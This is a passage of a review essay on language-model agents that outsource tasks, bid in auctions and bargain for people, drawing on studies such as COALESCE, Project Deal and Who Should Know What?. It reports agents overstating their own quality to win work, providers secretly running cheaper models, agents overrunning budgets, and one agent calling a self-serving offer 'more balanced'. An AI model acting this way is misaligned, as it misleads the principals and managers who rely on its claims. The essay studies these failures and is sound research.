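1. The manager estimates its own cost, including computing, energy, wear on its hardware and the value of other work it would have to postpone.
2. It estimates the full cost of each contractor, which is the price plus the costs of communication, delay, checking the result and risk.
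3. It gives each contractor a skill score, based on listed skills, similarity to the task description and past performance, and drops those below 0.7.
4. It ranks the rest on cost, reliability, speed and security. The best contractor is close to an imaginary ideal one and far from an imaginary worst one.
5. It outsources the task if the best contractor's score and its own confidence in the decision are both high enough. Otherwise it does the task itself.

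The cost of risk is the value of the task multiplied by the probability that something goes wrong. If a $10 task has a 5% chance of failure, a 1% chance of a security breach and a 10% chance of poor quality, the probability that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 15%. The contractor then has to be at least $1.54 cheaper to make up for the risk.

The manager skips the ranking one time in ten and picks a contractor at random, to learn about contractors it would otherwise never try. Bhatt and colleagues first tested the system in simulations, with statistical models in place of real agents. They then tested it with contractors that used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for work such as analysing financial documents.

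| | Simulation | Real models, with exploration | Real models, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | 41.8% | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Tasks outsourced | 33.0% | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Size of test | 239 runs | 240 tasks | 35 tasks |

In the simulations, savings were largest in small markets. They were 70.9% with five managers and ten contractors, and 35.4% with 50 managers and 100 contractors.

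The results with real models are hard to accept as they stand. Bhatt and colleagues put the cost of doing a task locally at $0.00002, while the cheapest contractor charged $0.80. At those prices, a manager could do all 240 tasks itself for less than half a cent, and outsourcing just one would raise the total more than a hundredfold. The 20.3% must therefore refer to some other measure of cost. They also report a saving of 344.4% on one task, but a saving cannot exceed 100% of the task's cost.

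The evidence on exploration is weak too. The run without it had only 35 tasks, of which the manager outsourced two. During the longer run, which included exploration, random choices made up 11.4% of decisions, the same as the share of tasks outsourced. Apparently the manager chose at random every time it outsourced a task, and never awarded one based on the ranking. Bhatt and colleagues themselves call the dependence on random choice a design flaw, and suggest exploring more selectively or using specialised agents to keep records on all contractors.

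### Choosing by self-reported quality

COALESCE's simulations assume that contractors describe their abilities honestly. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested what happens when some do not. Ten simulated contractors had true quality levels between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, while three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above all the others. Each result's quality was the contractor's true level plus a small random error. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules.

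| How the manager chose | Average quality | Share of tasks given to exaggerators |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Choosing by self-reported quality was worse than choosing at random because the three exaggerators won every task, however good the honest contractors were.

This outcome depends on how many contractors exaggerate and by how much. Prakash varied both, along with the number of contractors, and found that self-reports did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 settings. In most of those 10, at least 30% of contractors exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. With fewer or smaller exaggerations, self-reports could still do better than random choice.

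The test with real models was much smaller. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, the weaker Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted version claimed the highest quality. Under self-reporting, it won all ten reasoning tasks and scored 8.90 out of 10 on average. Selection by attested quality always chose Sonnet and scored 9.30, the same as random choice. The difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence because there were only ten tasks and Sonnet was also the judge.

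Prakash proposes labelling every quality claim with its source: the agent itself, the system's measurements of recent work, certification by a trusted organisation, or an outside benchmark. Managers could then ignore claims that agents make about themselves. The simulation gave the manager each contractor's true quality under the label "attested", so the score of 0.95 measures the value of perfect information. A real certificate can be out of date or cover a different kind of task, and Prakash leaves the design of a certification system to future work.

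### Honest agents that misjudge themselves

Language models often misjudge their own abilities without intending to deceive, unlike a postman who knowingly hides a letter. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict whether they could fix each of 93 software faults in one attempt, and how many tokens they would need. Three of the models had exactly the same success rate but gave very different estimates of their own abilities.

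| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |

These errors have a large effect on bids. If an agent receives its price only when it succeeds, and pays a penalty when it fails, its break-even bid is

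(token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

With a token cost of $0.10 and a penalty of $2, an agent that succeeds 80.6% of the time should bid $0.61. If it uses Gemini's figure for the success rate, it bids $0.26, and if it uses GPT-5.2's, it bids $1.32. Fradkin and Krishnan simulated auctions in which each model bid against a random maximum price of up to $1. Gemini won 84.6% of them and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

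Telling each model its past success rate and its usual error raised the average prediction from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual average of 79.0%. But average profit in the simulated auctions stayed about the same, because the models still could not tell which tasks they would fail. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better.

Another approach is to correct the agents' claims before comparing them. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, divide a question into steps and auction each step. An agent's bid is

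p^γ − β · cost,

where p is its confidence after correction, γ (at most 1) makes small differences between high values count for less, and β sets how much cost matters. The correction comes from earlier tasks with known answers. If an agent was right only 70% of the time when it claimed 90% on similar tasks, the auction treats its 90% as roughly 70%. The table compares the auction with giving everything to one strong model.

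| Test | One model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about research papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

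The auction did better than the single model on all five tests when it used corrected confidence, but worse on four of them when it used raw confidence. The gain with corrected confidence was largest on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right passage and the other at reasoning about it. The gain was negligible on SciCode, probably because the correction came from competition programming, a different kind of work. On MMLU-Pro, half of the 3.8-point gain came from dividing the questions into steps rather than from the auction. The auction needs a separate confidence query for every eligible agent at every step.

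### Paying for effort that nobody can observe

Even a well-chosen contractor may do less than it promised. A provider can win a task by advertising a large model and then run a cheaper one, because the manager sees only the answer. Economists had studied the same problem between employers and workers, and Sarit Kraus applied their incentive contracts to software agents in 1996. These contracts tie payment to the result, so the contractor gains from effort that the manager cannot see.

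Suppose a provider's large model costs it $3 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while its small model costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time. A flat fee gives it every reason to use the small one. If the manager pays w only for a success, the provider prefers the large model when

0.9w − 3 > 0.5w − 1,

which means that w must be more than $5. At just over $5, the manager pays about $4.50 on average and the provider earns $1.50 more than its cost. That profit is the price of not being able to observe which model ran. If a success is worth $10, the manager gains about $4.50 on average. It could instead accept the small model and pay $2 for each success, but would then gain only $4.

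Such a contract requires some way to judge the result, and careful checking costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the manager start with a rough evaluation and then decide whether a more expensive one is worthwhile. The manager commits to the rules for inspection and payment beforehand, so the provider can consider them when it chooses a model. The approach assumes that a more expensive model is more likely to get a high evaluation.

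*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, also from 2026, combines bidding with payment by result. Providers bid before the task is awarded, but the buyer settles the payment only after evaluating the answer.

### Budgets that stop an agent

Paying an agent by result does not limit what it spends along the way, which matters when the manager pays for the tokens. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a team's research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The team found out when it received a bill for $47,000.

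Ye and Tan's contracts specify the input, the output, the skills an agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. The manager can give each criterion a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set total. A separate program totals the agent's resource use after every action and stops the agent when any budget runs out. Sandholm and Lesser relied on penalties, but these have little effect on an agent that a developer creates for one task and then discards.

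An agent that subcontracts must divide its token budget. With 100,000 tokens, it might keep 10,000 in reserve and give three contractors 30,000 each. If the first uses only 20,000, the unused 10,000 go back into a common pool.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote programs and another tested them and asked for revisions. They worked on 70 problems twice, once under a contract with limits of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and made it far less variable. The agents solved 37 problems under the contract and 42 without it. This difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to reliably detect a real loss of that size.

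The 50,000-token limit probably contributed little to the saving, since average consumption was far below it. Under the contract, the agents also had half as many permitted rounds and knew how much budget they had left, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Ye and Tan ran three other experiments:

- Three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The budgets of the subcontracts never added up to more than the total.
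- Agents solved 50 logic puzzles with different limits on time and reasoning. They got 70% right in the most hurried setting and 86% in the most generous one, which used more tokens.
- Agents wrote urgent public messages for 24 crises. Contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its drafts and never submitted a message.

The monitoring program receives the token count for a call to a language model only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not interrupt the current one. In the research experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it.

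### Bidding against a central orchestrator

Most systems with several language-model agents have an orchestrator, a central model that decides which agent does what. Fradkin and Krishnan compared an orchestrator with bidding, using the same 50 software faults and the same six models as contractors for both. The orchestrator read descriptions of the task and the available models and chose a model directly.

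| How the system assigned tasks | Faults fixed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 did everything | 24 |
| Bidding, first run | 29 |
| Bidding, second run | 23 |
| Central orchestrator | 27 |
| Bidding, with each model told its own track record | 28 |

The two bidding runs followed the same procedure but differed by six faults, more than either run differed from the orchestrator, so the test does not show whether bidding or the orchestrator is better. In the second run, the overconfident Gemini won many tasks that other models would probably have done better. Bidding itself also used tokens, since every model had to read each task first. The first run used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million when GPT-5.2 worked alone.

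Better tools made a bigger difference than either method of assigning tasks. GPT-5.2 fixed 35 faults when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software with twice the time limit, but it used 321 million tokens.

The clearest result in favour of bidding comes from Google DeepMind's *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). In its market, agents buy and resell unfinished work. Suppose a correct answer earns $1. A writing agent expects to earn $0.89, after its own costs, from a question that comes with the right document, and bids $0.80 for it. A search agent that can find the document for $0.01 can therefore pay up to $0.79 for the question alone. Resale passes the final reward back along the chain to each agent that contributed, without a central planner dividing it up.

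This works only if agents compete at each step. A writing agent with no rivals can bid almost nothing, and the search agent then cannot cover its costs and drops out. In a simulated translation market with one agent per step, the chain collapsed this way. With four agents per step, every bidding method that Gemp and colleagues tried succeeded.

They then compared the market with a central agent on two kinds of questions. Answers to the first kind were spread over four document collections. The second kind, from HotpotQA, requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Costs include everything the market spent on language models.

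| System | Four collections: correct | Cost per task (US cents) | HotpotQA: correct | Cost per task (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Market of agents using the small model | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Central agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On the first kind of question, the market came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it cost eight times as much as a central agent using the same small model and was no more accurate. Most of that cost came from an assessor, a central language model that rated each agent's relevance at every step. Relying on this assessor makes the market less decentralised than its design suggests.

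The comparison also favours the market, because its agents learned to bid over many practice tasks, while the central agent had no such training. A small additional network in each agent sets the bids instead of the language model, because language models estimate their own chances of success poorly. The market's results depend heavily on the training method. With a less suitable one, the market got only 40.0% of the first kind of question right, fewer than the central agent.

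The market solved 74.8% of competition mathematics problems, with agents bidding to propose, check or improve a solution. An orchestrator using the same model solved 72.6% with a similar number of revisions. The difference is statistically significant but small, and again only the market was trained. These markets also handle one step at a time, so they cannot yet run parts of a task in parallel the way Smith's contractors did in 1980.

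## Markets in which language-model agents bargain

In the auctions for software repairs, several models bid for work from one operator. When agents buy and sell for different people, each has to look after its own side's interests, as the two couriers did. An agent that shops for a person also has to find out first what that person wants, whereas a courier's program could read its costs from a table. Economists call this person the agent's principal.

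### Swapping books in six offices

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude agents trade books on behalf of its employees. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then pitched the book, haggled and made deals with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

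The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better in 61% of cases, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. That is only about five pairs more than an agent would get right on average by guessing, though Anthropic considers it surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

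The agents traded well. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded.

A made-up example shows the difference between these two losses. Priya brings a crime novel, Quentin a history book and Rosa a book of poems. The table shows how much each of them would enjoy each book, out of ten.

| | Crime novel | History | Poems |
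|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Quentin | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Rosa | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The best allocation gives Priya the history, Quentin the poems and Rosa the crime novel, for a total of 21. Suppose Priya's agent wrongly estimates that she would give the poems 9 and the history 5. The best allocation based on those scores gives Priya the poems, Quentin the crime novel and Rosa the history. Its real total is 18, so the error lowers the total by 3 points even if the agents trade perfectly.

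The agents may not trade perfectly. If Priya's and Rosa's agents swap first, Priya gets the poems and Rosa gets the crime novel. Quentin would like the crime novel, but Rosa prefers it to his history book, so her agent refuses to swap and trading stops at a real total of 14. A three-way exchange could have avoided this further loss of 4 points, but better trading could not have recovered the first 3.

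Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Books are much simpler to allocate than tasks. A book involves no work that could fail or cost more than expected, and if each person takes home one book, its value to them does not depend on what else they get. Project Swap therefore reveals little about marginal costs or unreliable contractors. The loss from a poor briefing also applies to tasks, because a manager's agent has to know what its principal wants from a bid. In the telephone repair example, moving 0.02 of weight from time to price changed the winner, and a five-minute chat is unlikely to settle a person's priorities that precisely.

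### What a better model is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used money and a wider range of goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent had a $100 budget and instructions based on an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language, without following a fixed protocol or checking back with their principals. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

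The lack of information showed here too. One agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one of them. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know this.

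Participants represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

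The higher price moved $27 from the buyer to the seller but didn't change the total gain from the sale. The additional deals matter more to the market as a whole, if each one benefited both sides.

People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred those of the Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. People might notice larger losses, or losses on things they buy often, but in this market they had no easy way to find out what a better agent would have achieved.

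Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly affect whether it sold an item, the price it got or the price it paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining earned about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

*Agentic Interactions* gives more weight to the person behind the agent. The gender and personality of the people who wrote the instructions explained a substantial part of the outcomes, although the agents had no access to this information. People also differed considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals. This does not necessarily contradict Project Deal, which compared friendly and aggressive styles, because someone can choose either style and still describe their goals poorly. Claude also interviewed people in Project Deal to draw out their instructions,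 which may have helped those who would have written poor ones.

### When agents see each other's values

An agent should negotiate better when it has better information about its own principal, but it is less clear that the other side's agent should have the same information. A buyer's agent may need to know that its principal hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. If the seller's agent also learns the buyer's limit, it can ask for the full $1,000.

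Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested what such disclosure does to a market. They used ten recent models and, in the main experiments, gave every agent in a market the same one. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain. The agents met in three settings: a double auction, an exchange of several goods between two agents, and a bargain over the price of one item. In each, the researchers varied what an agent knew about the others:

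- With the least information, it knew only its own values or costs.
- With coarse information, it also had a rough guide to the others. In the auction, this was the order of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost.
- With full information, it had everyone's exact figures.

In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one unit. They all name a price at the same time and cannot change it. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The table shows what share of the greatest possible total gain the agents realised.

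| Model | Knowing only the order | Knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Erdogan and colleagues explain such losses by noting that information helps agents discover which trades are worthwhile, but also helps each agent capture a larger share of the gain. Once agents can find the good trades, more detail mainly helps them compete for that share. The auction results fit this explanation. Even with exact values, the prices from Opus and Grok paired buyers and sellers who could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain, but many pairs did not trade because the buyer offered less than the seller asked. With full information, sellers using any of the ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers using any model except Gemini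 3.7 Flash offered less relative to their values.

Suppose the item is worth $90, $80 and $70 to the three buyers and costs the sellers $20, $30 and $40. The greatest possible gain is $70 + $50 + $30 = $150.

| Bids | Asking prices | Trades | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55, $55, $55 | $55, $55, $55 | 3 | $150 |
| $55, $50, $45 | $45, $50, $55 | 2 | $120 |
| $47, $46, $45 | $63, $64, $65 | 0 | $0 |

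Any single price between $40 and $70 would let all three pairs trade. When everyone names $55, nobody can gain by changing only their own price, so the best result is also an equilibrium. But the buyers can see that every seller could accept $45, and the sellers can see that every buyer could pay $65. If each side expects the other to concede, nobody trades. An agent that knows only how the others' values and costs rank cannot tell how far it could push them, so a price close to its own value or cost is safer.

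This may also be why the size of the margin mattered. When even the last worthwhile trade offered a large gain, buyers and sellers had a wide range of prices to disagree about, and exact values reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models. When the last worthwhile trade offered only a small gain, exact values led to more trades for several models, probably because the agents could see the narrow range in which the price had to lie.

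Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private values prevent some worthwhile trades. Disclosing those values might help, but their theorem does not guarantee that fully informed agents will trade efficiently, particularly when they name a price once and cannot revise it.

### Finding a better exchange or taking more of it

In the second setting, two agents exchange goods without money. Each can see what both of them hold but not what the goods are worth to the other. They have eight messages to reach an agreement. An agent given coarse information learns which goods the other prefers, and an agent given full information learns the exact value of each unit.

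Erdogan and colleagues describe one market in which two Claude Sonnet 5 agents agreed on a different exchange at each level of information. The gains in the table come from illustrative values that reproduce the reported percentages. A unit of good X is worth 2 to agent A and 5 to agent B, and a unit of good Y is worth 4 to A and 1 to B.

| Information | A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Share of the best total |
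|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 1 X | 1 Y | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Coarse | 2 X | 2 Y | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| Full | 1 X | 2 Y | 6 | 3 | 75% |

Learning the other side's preferences helped the agents find the best exchange. When A knew B's exact values, it could also tell that B would still gain from giving two units for one. That trade raised A's gain by 2 compared with the best exchange and lowered B's by 5.

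This market is not typical of Claude Sonnet 5. Over 90 markets, its agents' average gains rose from 72.1% of the maximum with coarse information to 85.6% with exact values. Gains also rose for GPT-6 Luna's agents, from 68.9% to 79.0%. But they fell from 97.7% to 90.8% for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2% to 88.4% for GPT-5.1. These last two were already close to the maximum with coarse information, so they had little room to improve.

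Erdogan and colleagues counted how often an agent made a counter-offer that raised its own gain but lowered both the other agent's gain and the total. When the agents had exact values, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 such offers per negotiation in markets where agent B had more opportunity to make them. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these offers, but its total gains rose because its agents found better exchanges.

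Good exchanges are much harder to find with ten goods than with two. Disclosing exact values in the ten-good case raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%, although disclosure had reduced them with two goods. Real task allocation usually resembles the ten-good case, since a carrier with twenty parcels has many possible exchanges to consider.

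Agents can also learn about each other by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues extended negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents began with the least information, but by only 2.8 points if they began with exact values. Agents can instead give their exact values to a mediator, which proposes the exchange with the highest total gain. Either agent can refuse it. This gave nearly optimal results in the markets where direct negotiation did better with coarse information, but it partly restores the central planner and assumes that both sides report their values honestly.

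### Ultimatums and even splits

Bargaining over one item allows a closer comparison with theory. A seller and a buyer take turns to name a price or respond, with a limit of two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or refuse. Every agreement produces the same total gain, so the price decides only how the two sides share it. Erdogan and colleagues score an agreement at price p by

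4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the item's value to the buyer and c its cost to the seller. This is Nash's product of gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1. A split of 75% to 25% scores 0.75, and one of 95% to 5% scores 0.19.

With four messages, disclosing exact values raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rate rose from 80% to 100%, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Disclosure made these bargains far less equal, but more efficient if social welfare is the sum of the two gains, because fewer worthwhile deals failed.

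Game theory predicts this inequality. In all three versions, the agent that starts also makes the last offer. If both agents know all the values and neither loses by waiting, the other agent should accept any last offer that leaves it a small gain. The starter can therefore refuse every earlier offer and keep almost the whole gain. Rubinstein's more even division does not apply, because in his model there is no last offer and bargainers lose by waiting. The table compares the prediction with the seller's average share when both sides had exact values.

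| | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With two messages, GPT-5.1 behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. With six, it moved towards an even split, although the last offer was as powerful as before. Claude Opus 5.5 departed further from the theory, with the score of its agreements rising from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. With Grok 4.7, the starter kept most of its advantage. Because the number of messages and the choice of model both change the outcome, a designer cannot predict results from the game's equilibrium alone.

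Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with any self-interest. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations with the least information and 5.6% of those with coarse information, although it had been given its own value or cost. It never did so with exact values. In one exchange of goods, GPT-5.1 described a counter-offer as "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even deal.

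### Does a fixed protocol help?

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether stricter rules make language models bargain more as theory predicts. Pairs of agents bargained in three ways: in free conversation, through a fixed sequence of offers and replies, and through the same sequence with a program that checked each message against the rules before passing it on. The researchers used two models and ran 30 trials of each version.

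In free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97% of trials and the other in 93.3%. With the fixed sequence, both always agreed. The difference is one or two failed negotiations out of 30, which could easily be chance. The benefit looked much larger in a first analysis because the software that read the conversations had missed some agreements. Checking the messages made the outcomes more consistent for both models.

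The researchers also ran a sealed-bid auction under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which makes bidding one's true valuation the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, but its bids were close to its true valuations, and the item always went to the agent that valued it most. Small errors do no harm in such an auction unless two agents have nearly equal valuations. Still, a designer who chooses this rule to encourage honest bids should not assume that every model will bid honestly.

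In a third task, three agents had to divide items fairly, and their success rate was only 4.2%. Albayaydh and Zhao do not consider this a usable measurement of how well models share.

They suggest that language models may concede too early because developers train them to please people. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, agents demanded too much. Those agents were told to maximise their own gain, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of models may also explain part of it, because the models in the auctions differed widely from one another under identical instructions.

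### Invented traders and real people

The experiments differ in where an agent's knowledge of its own side comes from.

| Study | For whom the agents trade | Form of exchange | What an agent knows about its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Swap | Employees with a book to give away | Open trading floor | A chat of about five minutes |
| Project Deal | 69 employees | Open market for a week | An interview of under ten minutes |
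| Erdogan and colleagues | Invented traders | Two agents, or an auction among six | Exact values |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Invented traders | Single bargains and auctions | Exact values |

With invented traders, researchers can calculate the best result and repeat a market with only one thing changed. But because each agent receives its exact values, these experiments leave out the misunderstandings that caused most of the loss in Project Swap. Project Deal had real principals and real goods, but researchers cannot tell from its prices and number of deals how close the market came to the best allocation. Project Swap asked people to rank books, which provided both real preferences and a way to score the agents.

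The participants' aims may also have affected the results. Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues, and Project Swap was meant to find everyone a book they would enjoy. One participant in Project Deal told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Agents for competing firms might demand more, as the agents in the double auction did, and so lose more through trading itself.

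Such firms would probably also use different models. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four of their models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). In the double auction, exact values lowered the total gain for every pairing, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points, so the losses do not depend on an agent facing a copy of itself. Yale researchers have compared five leading models on a larger scale, in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but the university's announcement did not name the models or say which did best, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026).

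Large markets may cause further problems. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from 2025 with agents on both sides, produced high social welfare under ideal conditions, but results worsened as the market grew. Some agents fell for manipulation, and agents favoured whoever answered fastest. This preference for speed would matter in a contract net, where a manager that takes the first acceptable bid rewards speed over quality. The newer models may have overcome these faults, but an auction among six traders is too small to test this.
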